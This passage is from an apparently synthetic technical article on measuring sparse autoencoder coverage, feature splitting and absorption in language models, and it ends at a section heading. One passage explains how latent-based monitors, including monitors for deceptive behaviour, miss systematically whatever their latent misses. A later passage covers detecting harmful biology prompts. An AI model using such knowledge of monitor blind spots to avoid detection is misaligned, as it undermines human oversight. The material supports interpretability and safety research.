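# Evaluating sparse autoencoder feature coverage and feature splitting on natural text

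## What a sparse autoencoder is and what can go wrong with a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active units drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers train SAEs hoping that each unit, or latent, will stand for one thing a person can name, such as a bug in a program, a London borough or a word beginning with S. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

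Anyone who relies on such a dictionary needs to know which concepts it fails to represent. A dictionary's coverage is the share of concepts on a stated list that have a suitable latent or small set of latents. A related problem is feature splitting, in which a concept that a single latent represents in one dictionary is split among several narrower latents in another, usually larger, dictionary.

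### Activations and shared directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Most work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) takes this vector from the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel that every component of the model reads from and adds its output to.

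Interpreting the vector one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. On this view, the model represents things with features, which are directions in the space of activations, and it has more features than the space has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap.

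*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of superposition, in which a vector of two numbers represents three features whose directions sit 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, measuring the vector along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative readings to zero then recovers the correct strengths exactly. Because there are more features than numbers, at least one number has to help represent several features. The method fails when all three features are equally active, because their directions cancel and the vector is the same as if none were active. Superposition therefore depends on features being sparse, that is, rarely active together.

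None of this has been established for large models. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis and point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons. Shi and colleagues review evidence that models arrange days and months in circles, so some concepts may not be single directions. An SAE still assumes that features are sparse and linear, and its output reflects that assumption.

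### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$, with $D$ numbers, into a vector $z$ of $L$ latent activations, most of them zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$. In the general form that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, give:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

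$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{L} z_i\, d_i$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are matrices of learned weights, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets. The function $\sigma$ sets many values to zero; the simplest choice, ReLU, zeroes everything negative. The vector $d_i$, column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the decoder direction of latent $i$. Latent $i$ fires on a token when $z_i$ is above zero, and it then adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

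Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, uses $S(z)$ to penalise codes that are not sparse. The optional third term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.

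The standard choice for $S(z)$ is the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations. It replaces a count of the active latents, which gives no useful gradient for training because it does not change when an activation shrinks slightly. However, the SAE could halve the L1 penalty and keep the same reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of the directions or, as in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), by multiplying each activation by the length of its direction inside the penalty. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token, BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of $k$ per token across a batch, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.

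This loss has no term for concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovering a specified underlying structure as a separate goal from the reconstruction and sparsity that training optimizes. Most of the problems described below arise from the difference between these goals.

### Width, L0 and dead latents

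The width of an SAE, $L$, is the number of latents in its dictionary. The designer chooses $L$, which need not equal the unknown number of features in the model.

L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. In all three, fewer than 300 latents fired per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

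Width overstates the size of the working dictionary, because some latents never fire. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it stayed silent over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million latents that were not dead, so the last eightfold increase in width produced a little over a fourfold increase in working latents. However, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which uses the same 10-million-token rule, reports that an auxiliary loss removed almost all dead latents by the end of training.

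Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample of text, especially when its concept is rare. Suppose a latent works perfectly but its concept appears on average once in 50 million tokens. If the occurrences are independent, a sample of 10 million tokens has about an 82% chance of containing none of them, in which case the latent will look dead.

### Five things that can happen to a concept

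Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens, 100 of which are punctuation (50 commas, 40 full stops and 10 question marks), and the language model has a feature for punctuation in general as well as features for each mark. An SAE trained on the model's activations could treat the general concept in five ways.

| Outcome for "punctuation" | What fires on a comma | What fires on a question mark |
|---|---|---|
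| Own latent | a punctuation latent | the same punctuation latent |
| Split | a comma latent | a question-mark latent |
| Absorbed | a punctuation latent | a question-mark latent only |
| Mixed | a latent for punctuation blended with sentence endings | the same blended latent, more strongly |
| No latent | latents for other properties of the text | latents for other properties of the text |

In the best case, a concept has its own latent, which may fire alongside narrower ones. For example, one latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that it also fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages.

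When the concept of punctuation splits into narrow latents, each one may be readable, but no single latent represents "punctuation" any more. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and notes that the lost category may be one the model itself uses.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still looks right on inspection. It does not fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent carries the general direction there. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, describes a typical example in which a "starts with S" latent fires on 95% of the right tokens but not on an arbitrary 5%. In the invented passage, a reader who looked only at the punctuation latent's strongest firings would see commas and full stops and find nothing wrong.

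A latent can mix concepts in more than one way. An SAE with too few latents can lower its reconstruction error by blending parts of correlated features into one latent, which the *Feature Hedging* paper calls hedging. Its simplest experiment used an SAE with one latent and two artificial features, the second of which occurred only with the first. The latent should have learned only the first feature, but it also picked up part of the second, about a quarter as strongly. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Chanin and colleagues tested widths from 128 to 65,536 and found some hedging at every width, though far less in the wider SAEs. Absorption tends to get worse as an SAE widens, so changing the width alone tends to reduce one problem while worsening the other. Even independent concepts can end up in one latent. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a single "red triangle"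 latent instead of separate latents for red and for triangles.

A concept may also have no latent at all, not even a narrow or blended one. This can happen because the dictionary is too small, the concept is too rare in the training text, or the model never represented it at the layer the autoencoder was trained on.

### No latent does not mean no information

An SAE often retains a concept even when a search finds no latent for it. Let $p$ be the model's punctuation direction, and let $c$, $s$ and $q$ be the extra directions for commas, full stops and question marks. A split dictionary can hold three latents with decoder directions $p + c$, $p + s$ and $p + q$. Whichever one fires, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ includes $p$. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labelled vectors, could easily find punctuation in $\hat{x}$ even though no latent is devoted to it.

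Several general latents can also together identify a narrow concept. For example, a dictionary might have no question-mark latent, but have one latent for "a sentence ends here" and another for "someone is asking something". If both fire together only at question marks, the pair identifies the mark exactly. Lamsiyah and colleagues make this point about splitting and absorption in real dictionaries, warning against "equating an inactive coordinate with absent information".

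Information is actually lost if the SAE reconstructs question marks and full stops as the same vector, because whatever distinguished them is then in the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. If a linear probe can tell them apart in $x$ but not in $\hat{x}$, that points to a loss in the SAE. If it fails on both, that suggests the model had no linearly readable distinction between them, though Shi and colleagues show that a nonlinear method can sometimes read a feature that every linear method reads badly.

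Which kind of absence matters depends on how the autoencoder is used. Someone who swaps $\hat{x}$ into the model in place of $x$ needs $\hat{x}$ to preserve the information about the concept. Someone who wants to read individual latents, or to raise an alarm when a particular one fires, needs a latent for the concept.

### Proxy tasks, direct metrics and the four-cell count

Evaluators measure these things in two ways. They can use a proxy task, such as telling punctuation from other tokens with only a few latents, and treat the score on labelled data as an estimate of coverage. Or they can use a direct metric, computed from the latents themselves, such as whether one latent matches the concept, how many share it, or how often the matching latent fails to fire. The two can disagree without either being wrong. In the split dictionary above, a classifier using three latents identifies punctuation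 perfectly, while the best single latent, the one for commas, finds only half of it.

Both kinds of measurement usually use the same small table. In the absorbed case, for example, the punctuation latent might fire on every comma and full stop, on no question marks, and incorrectly on 30 other tokens.

| | Punctuation | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 90 | 30 |
| Latent silent | 10 | 870 |

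Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 90 out of 120, or 0.75. Recall is the share of true cases on which the latent fires, 90 out of 100, or 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.90}{0.75 + 0.90} \approx 0.82$$

Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute. This latent classifies 96% of tokens correctly, but a latent that never fired would score 90%, because most tokens are not punctuation.

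F1 also has a limitation: it counts errors but doesn't show where they fall. The recall of 0.90 is an average of 1.0 on commas and full stops and zero on question marks. The same thing happens in real SAEs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines a latent in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary that had an F1 of 0.81 as a detector of words starting with S but did not fire on the word "short".

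The counts also depend on how strongly a latent must activate to count as firing. Templeton and colleagues found that weak activations matched a latent's apparent meaning less well than strong ones, so raising the threshold above zero will usually increase precision and reduce recall.

### Unknown features and unreliable monitors

These problems are hard to check for because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to measure whether their SAE was working and reported finding nothing satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues still had no gold standard, so they used the training loss as a rough guide.

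An SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well and still miss almost all of the right features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data in which Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features to be found, then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on the result. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about two thirds of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a close match among the latents. The SAE's design greatly affected recovery, since a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions in a similar test. Random directions also lack the correlations and hierarchies of language, so the experiment is only a partial guide to natural text.

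With real models, evaluators therefore fall back on concepts that people can name and label. Barez and colleagues caution that networks may also represent things that humans have no words for. A human list will leave those out, so a coverage score depends on the list as much as on the dictionary.

Gaps in what a latent detects matter most clearly in monitoring, one of the uses Bricken and colleagues had in mind from the start, where an alarm is raised when a latent fires. The monitor misses whatever its latent misses, and the pattern of the misses matters as much as their number. A latent that failed at random on one case in ten would miss three independent cases in a row only once in a thousand times, but a latent that fails on one kind of case will miss that kind every time. Chanin and colleagues raise this concern about latents for bias and deceptive behaviour, where a user needs to know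 that the latent tracks the whole behaviour.

Even a latent that fires on many forms of a concept may not cover all of them. One latent in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary fires on misspelled variables, division by zero, array overflows and several other programming errors, in more than one language. Templeton and colleagues had not established that it covers every kind of error, and they suspected that many other latents represent the rest.

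## Choosing the concepts, the text and the baselines

A coverage figure depends on a list of concepts, a score for how well a latent matches a concept, and a threshold for what counts as a match. For a list $C$, a score $s(j,c)$ for latent $j$ on concept $c$, and a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j s(j,c) \ge \tau\Big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the best latent for the concept reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise.

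The split dictionary from the punctuation example has one latent per mark and a coverage of 100% on a list of just the three marks. On a list whose only entry is "punctuation", its best match is the comma latent, with a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Coverage of that list is zero if the evaluator requires an F1 of 0.8, but 100% under the standard in *Tree SAE* (2026), which counts a latent as representing a first-letter concept if its F1 exceeds 0.4.

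The score should also penalise false firings. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, define "coverage" differently, as the share of a category's tokens on which at least one of $k$ chosen latents fires. This is the group's recall, so a latent that fired on every token would score 100%. For each part of speech, they took the smallest group of latents that reached 95%. Most groups kept about the same recall on new text, but they overlapped heavily, and by their figures roughly three or four of the 17 groups fired on a typical token.

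Evaluators cannot avoid these choices by using the model's own concepts as the list. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that one could infer such a list from an SAE only if the SAE's width is close to the true number of concepts and its features are at a level of detail that people can check. Both conditions are hard to confirm for any particular SAE.

### Where the labels come from

Word lists are the easiest source of concepts to use. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses ten families of words, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals, and finds their members in the Pile, a large collection of English text. The labels can be wrong when a word has more than one meaning, as "May" and "Turkey" do. Properties computed from spelling, such as a word's first letter, have almost no label error and take no effort to label, but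 they describe only a word's form.

Labelled document sets cover topics and attitudes. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) uses news topics, encyclopedia categories and emotions, as well as parts of speech and named entities. Reusing such sets takes little work, but the label usually belongs to a whole document, so it may be wrong for a particular sentence, such as a complaint in a five-star review.

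Syntactic annotation labels every word in context. The main source is Universal Dependencies, a shared scheme for marking grammar across languages. *Counting trees* (2025) lists 17 parts of speech, 24 morphological features such as number, and 37 relations between words among its categories. *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC* (2026) counts 319 annotated collections in 179 languages, produced by more than 700 contributors. New annotation needs trained people, but an evaluator can reuse these collections. Bondielli and colleagues used the English GUM collection, which has 252,284 tokens of academic, legal, news, social media and other writing. Some of their apparent errors came from the annotation rules, which classify words as different as "like", "well" and "God" as interjections in some contexts.

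SAEBench's probing task included no parts of speech, so Chanin and colleagues built a set of seven from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of annotated text. They wanted frequent, general concepts, which they expected absorption and hedging to affect most.

WordNet, a lexical database of English, would allow a much longer list of concepts. *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (2019) reports that it has 155,000 words in 117,000 groups of synonyms, with links from narrow concepts to broader ones. These links would help in studying splitting because they specify in advance which concepts fall under which. But no SAE test on text appears to have used WordNet's hierarchy as its concept list. WordNet's entries are word meanings, so someone would have to label the meaning of each word in the test text.

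A language model can label any concept a person can describe, but every judgement costs money. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had a model judge only 1,000 of 5,000 texts for this reason. It also told the model to accept text merely related to a concept, which makes the labels generous. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* adds that a judge's scores can be noisy and depend on how well the judge represents the concept. If the judge and the model under study have the same blind spot, the test may not reveal it.

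Language models can also write test text, which is particularly useful for counterexamples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines a latent that fired on passages of step-by-step reasoning but also fired strongly on a sentence about organic eggs in a recipe. The latent was responding to vocabulary common in word problems, which ordinary examples of reasoning would not have shown.

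### Three evaluation designs

An evaluator can start from a concept, from a latent or from a pair of dictionaries.

| Design | Procedure | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept to latent | Label text for a concept, then search for latents that fire on it | Listed concepts with no good latent; cases that the best latent misses | Concepts missing from the list; everything else the latent stands for |
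| Latent to text | Collect text on which a latent fires, describe it, then test the description on new text | Unexpected concepts; descriptions that are too broad or too narrow | Concepts that have no latent |
| Dictionary to dictionary | Match the latents of two SAEs by direction or by firing pattern | Latents that split, recur or disappear as the width or training run changes | Concepts missing from both; whether a recurring latent means anything |

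Only the concept-to-latent design measures coverage directly, but its results can look better than they are. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. In the paper's illustration, three latents cover every example of a tiger, but one of them also covers cars. An evaluator who starts from tigers and checks only for missed examples would accept all three latents. An evaluator who starts from a latent and checks all the inputs on which it fires would find the cars.

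*SAGE* (2025) uses the latent-to-text design. A language model proposes what a latent detects, then writes short test sentences, including some that should not activate it. Comparing dictionaries needs no labels, which makes it attractive for finding splits. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that finding the same feature in several dictionaries does not validate its meaning.

### Tokens, documents and chunks

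Most SAEs encode one token at a time, but most of the labels above apply to words or documents, so the evaluator has to relate the token encodings to those labels.

Tokenisers often split even a single word into pieces, so an evaluation has to choose which piece to read the activation at. Bondielli and colleagues use the first piece, while Chanin and colleagues use the last. The models in both studies process text from left to right, so the activation at the first piece contains no information from the rest of the word. A miss there may only mean that the first piece was not enough to determine the word's class.

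For a document label, the evaluator has to pool the activations from many tokens into one score. The maximum activation shows whether the latent fires anywhere in the document, and the mean measures how much it fires overall. Longer texts give a latent more chances to fire by mistake. If a latent fires wrongly on one token in 1,000, independently each time, it will fire at least once in about 3% of 32-token passages and 40% of 512-token passages. If any firing counts as a detection, the same latent will therefore have much lower precision on longer documents.

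The same SAE can also give different results depending on whether the evaluator averages over tokens before or after encoding. Suppose that in a passage of 100 tokens a latent's value before ReLU is 10 on one token and −1 on each of the others. If the SAE encodes each token first, ReLU removes the negative values and the average activation is 0.1. If the evaluator averages the model's activations first, the latent's value before ReLU is (10 − 99)/100, or −0.89, and ReLU sets it to zero, so the concept is missing from the code.

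Training an SAE on averaged activations also changes which concepts it learns. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using activations from either single tokens or averages over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They then randomly sampled 1,000 latents from each SAE and examined passages on which each latent fired strongly. A latent passed if at least six of ten passages shared a stable meaning or function that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. About 35% of latents passed in the SAE that reconstructed chunk averages, compared with 17% in a standard BatchTopK SAE. In another test, they removed cue words such as "wait" and looked for reasoning in which the writer abandons one approach and tries another. The chunk SAE detected 66% of cases, and the two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. A list of broad themes will therefore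 tend to favor chunk SAEs, and a list of spellings or word forms would probably favor token SAEs.

Cutting text at a fixed length can separate a label from its evidence. If a review's only complaint is in the last paragraph and the evaluator keeps only the first 128 tokens, a complaint latent that doesn't fire will count as a miss. Cutting text into chunks also removes earlier context and creates more opening tokens, which can have unusual activations. Bondielli and colleagues found latents that fired on the first token of their short test sentences, regardless of its part of speech. When they added a word at the front, the activations moved to that word.

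### Running text, bare words and templates

In running text, common words dominate the score. A latent that fires only on "the" could have fairly high recall for determiners because "the" is so frequent, even though it misses "a", "this" and all the others. Testing on isolated vocabulary items counts each word once and would reveal this low coverage, but it removes the context that distinguishes the noun "drink" from the verb, and it puts every word at the start of the input. Computing recall for each distinct word in running text and then averaging gives each word equal weight and keeps the context.

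Fixed templates hold the context constant, but the result can depend on the template. Bondielli and colleagues tested their groups of latents on simple sentences made from 180 nouns and verbs. Recall was 0.97 to 0.98 in sentences such as "I see the dog" and 0.80 to 0.85 in sentences such as "There is a dog". Precision averaged only 0.19 across all the templates. Templates can also remove the variety a concept should cover. Where the determiner was always "the", the determiner latents could respond to only one word.

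A change to an SAE can have a small effect on one test and a large effect on another. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* groups several directions into one unit. On GPT-2, reducing the group size from six directions to two raised absorption from 11.3% to 13.9% on the standard first-letter test, and from 23.9% to 43.4% on the ten word families in natural text. The gap between the tests may be due to the text, but it may also be due to the scoring, because the first-letter test scored single latents while the word-family test scored whole groups.

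Templates help isolate functions that no word label can identify. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-2B random word sequences in which the correct next word was the one that had followed the same sequence earlier. The word to copy changed from prompt to prompt, so no list of words could describe what a copying latent detects. The latents they found for copying and rule-following tasks did not overlap with those for recalling a city's country. A list of only factual concepts would therefore have missed the copying and rule-following latents.

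Templates also let the evaluator change one thing at a time. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, a study of image models, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differed in a single attribute, such as a bird's belly pattern. Wider SAEs matched the human labels better but tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. Some of the better matches may therefore have come from things that merely occur alongside the attribute. The same could happen with text, so it makes sense to measure coverage on running text and then check the matches on controlled pairs.

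### Words with several meanings

Words with more than one meaning provide natural controlled pairs, since the token stays the same while the concept changes. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a test built from an existing dataset of words in context. It has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with "space" for astronauts and "space" between teeth.

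They put each sentence into a fixed format and recorded which latent fired most strongly on the shared word. The SAE is right about a pair of sentences if the top latent is the same when the word has the same meaning in both, and different when the meanings differ. They call the share of same-meaning pairs it gets right recall, and the share of different-meaning pairs it gets right specificity.

Specificity is easy to inflate. Minegishi and colleagues found that an SAE with random activations reached the maximum specificity because its top latent almost always changed. They recommended accuracy or F1 as safer single measures, but F1 can reward an SAE whose top latent never changes. Such an SAE would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67 even though it distinguishes no meanings. Its accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing, so accuracy is the better choice.

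In the main comparison, ReLU SAEs had a higher F1 than JumpReLU SAEs, and TopK SAEs had the lowest. Accuracy also rose with width, but levelled off at about 64 times the size of the model's activation vector. These SAEs were trained by default on text from the same dataset as the test data, so the results may not carry over to SAEs trained on general text.

PS-Eval also does not show that either meaning has its own latent. PS-Eval's designers acknowledge that the strongest latent may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning. For example, two sentences about space could have different top latents because only one mentions a jungle.

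### Checking that the model represents the concept

Before attributing a missing concept to the SAE, the evaluator should train a linear probe for it on the original activations, using the same labels and text. Suppose a list has 100 concepts, probes detect 80 of them, and the SAE has good latents for 60 of those 80. The SAE's coverage is 60% of the list but 75% of the concepts known to be linearly readable. Reporting both figures helps readers distinguish concepts the SAE missed from those the probes could not find in the model's activations.

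The probe gives only a rough ceiling because it learns from a limited number of labels. When the probe succeeds and the latent search fails, there are several possible explanations, and Lamsiyah and colleagues list the dictionary's constraints, its training data and the encoding procedure. For document labels, the probe needs pooling as good as the SAE's, because a weakly pooled baseline can make the SAE look better than it is.

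Bondielli and colleagues ran this check for parts of speech in LLaMA-3-8B. A probe on the original activations at layer 30 had an accuracy of 0.92, and one on the SAE's latents had 0.88, so the SAE had lost a little of the readable information. A probe on the model's input embeddings also had an accuracy of 0.88. These embeddings depend only on the token, not its context, so the test gives little evidence that the SAE had captured grammar beyond the usual class of each word.

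They also ran a control that assigned each distinct word a random part of speech. The probe's accuracy fell to 0.54, and they concluded that word identity played a minor role. The embedding result makes that hard to accept. Real parts of speech are much easier to predict from words than random ones, so a probe using little more than word identity could do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

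### Scoring the raw dimensions in the same way

The evaluator should also compute the coverage score for the individual numbers in the activation vector, or for the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which they vary most. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether the SAE has improved on the original activations.

The clearest warning comes from a study of satellite data rather than text. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied a model that represents each small square of land with 64 numbers. They counted how many of 159 map classes, such as types of land cover, had at least one matching dimension or latent. They scored each match by the probability that a random member of the class has a higher activation than a random non-member, which is 0.5 by chance. A dimension or latent whose activation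 stayed low on the class could also count as a match.

At a threshold of 0.60, the 64 raw dimensions covered 151 classes and the principal components covered 153. The SAEs, each with 1,024 latents, covered between 111 and 146. Benson and colleagues warn that coverage must use the same statistic for every representation. If each unit were credited only for its best class, the raw dimensions could cover at most 64 classes, and the counting rule would give the SAEs an advantage.

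But the raw dimensions were much less specific. When Benson and colleagues sorted the classes into 20 broader groups, a typical raw dimension matched 12 of them, while 88% of the latents in one SAE matched at most one. Many of those latents matched nothing on the list, so measuring specificity doesn't replace measuring coverage either.

Even when the same statistic is applied to everything, it can put latents that split a concept at a disadvantage. A latent that fires on a share $p$ of a class and never outside it scores $0.5 + p/2$ on this measure. If four latents divide a concept equally, each scores 0.625, so the concept counts as covered at a threshold of 0.60 and as missing at 0.65. When Benson and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65, the coverage of their BatchTopK SAE fell from 140 classes to 116, while that of the raw dimensions fell only from 151 to 147.

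## Searching for a latent that matches each concept

The most direct way to measure coverage is to go through a list of concepts and look for a latent that stands for each one. Templeton and colleagues did this in May 2024 with their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, using a search with three steps:

1. They gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token, the first point at which the model has seen the whole name.
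2. They took the five latents with the highest activations and had Claude 3 Sonnet describe what each one fires on.
3. A person read the descriptions and judged whether any of them singled out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

The judgement in step 3 could depend on small differences in wording. A latent described as responding to mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Richard Feynman did not count, but one described as responding to such physicists, "especially" Feynman, barely did.

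Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs on request and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found. That is plausible, but the model's ability to list the boroughs doesn't prove that it has a direction for each one at the layer they studied. A linear probe for each borough, trained on activations from that layer, would have been a better check.

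Wider dictionaries covered more concepts. For example, the two larger ones had a group of earthquake latents with no apparent counterpart in the smallest. Some of the extra latents only subdivided concepts that already had a latent, as when a single San Francisco latent split into eleven narrower ones.

### The frequency rule

Templeton and colleagues also studied what determines whether a concept gets a latent. They used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They favoured concepts whose names are single words with few other common meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data.

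Elements that appeared frequently in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or not at all did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to have a latent was about the same in all four categories. In each dictionary, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents.

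The results for the three dictionaries also fell on roughly the same curve once Templeton and colleagues adjusted for the number of alive latents. If $f_c$ is the share of tokens that name concept $c$ and $N$ is the number of alive latents, then

$$P(c \text{ has a latent}) \approx g(f_c N),$$

where $g$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 when $f_c N$ is slightly below 1.

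The largest dictionary had about 12 million alive latents, and one over 12 million is about $8.3 \times 10^{-8}$, or 83 mentions per billion tokens. A concept with 200 mentions per billion tokens would probably have a latent, and one with 20 probably would not. For the smaller dictionaries, with roughly 1.0 and 2.7 million alive latents, the same calculation gives about 970 and 370 mentions per billion. Using the largest dictionary's full width of 34 million, which includes dead latents, would give 30, which is far too low. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion alive latents.

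Coverage therefore depends heavily on how common the listed concepts are. A list of capital cities would score much better than a list of villages on the same dictionary, so it makes sense to report coverage separately for common and rare concepts.

Templeton and colleagues suggest a possible link to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as common as the most common one. If an SAE with $N$ working latents learned the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest concept it covered would have a frequency proportional to $1/N$. That would explain why the threshold falls as the dictionary grows, but not why it is so close to $1/N$ rather than some other multiple of it.

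### Weak points in the search

The frequency counts are rough because Templeton and colleagues searched for each name with a space on either side. They note that this gives false matches for the element lead, since "lead" is also a verb. The search would also miss names followed by a comma or full stop, and symbols such as "Pb". If it typically found only half of the real mentions, the true threshold would be nearly $2/N$. The curves for the three dictionaries would still line up, because the same error would affect all of them. The finding that the threshold falls in proportion to dictionary size is therefore more reliable than the exact value of the threshold.

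The number of alive latents is also uncertain, because a working latent for a rare concept can look dead in a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that fires at random, on average once every 12 million tokens, is close to the largest dictionary's threshold and has about a 43% chance of never firing in that sample.

The search can miss a latent because it looks at only the five strongest. Up to about 300 latents fire on an average token, so the right one could easily rank lower. A different experiment by Templeton and colleagues shows that the strongest latents are not always the most informative. They gave the model a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". A latent for sadness was one of the two that contributed most to the prediction "sad", but it was not among the three with the highest average activation over the prompt, excluding latents that fired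 on the start-of-text token. One of those three responded to the phrase "want to be" and another to the word "alone".

Using only one prompt per concept could also make the search miss a good latent, or count as a full match one that detects only part of the concept. The August issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary results, reports that latents often fire on one prompt but not on another that seems to fit their description equally well. For example, a "flower" latent might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

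The human judgement excludes broad latents, but it counts a latent that matches only part of a concept and doesn't measure how often that latent misses the concept elsewhere. It also relies on the model's descriptions being accurate. Anyone repeating the test could use several raters and mix in descriptions from unrelated prompts to measure how often raters accept a false match.

### Whose training data matters

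A rare concept could lack a latent because the SAE was trained on too few examples of it, or because the language model was trained on too few to form a clear feature. Templeton and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they trained the SAEs on text very similar to the model's training text.

The September issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes later work on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the largest dictionary had few latents specific to biological weapons, and the researchers added synthetic text on the subject to the SAE's training data. Before the change, the most relevant latents were about dangerous or illegal items in general, but afterwards the most useful latent for recognising harmful biology prompts was specifically about modifying pathogens. The SAE's own training data therefore affects which latents it learns, at least for some concepts.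 The report does not give the number of mentions a concept needed before and after the change, so it doesn't show how far the threshold moved.

Evidence from other languages is harder to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that a sample of its SAE training corpus was 74% English, with the rest in German, Spanish, French and Italian. All five had fewer language-specific latents than the other languages in the study, which must have been very rare in the training text. The frequency rule is about whether a particular concept has a latent, not how many latents a language has, so this result doesn't contradict it. Latents for common topics may fire in several major languages and so not count as specific to any of them. Still, the result suggests that the makeup of the training text is not enough to predict which latents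 an SAE will learn.

### The closest test on other models

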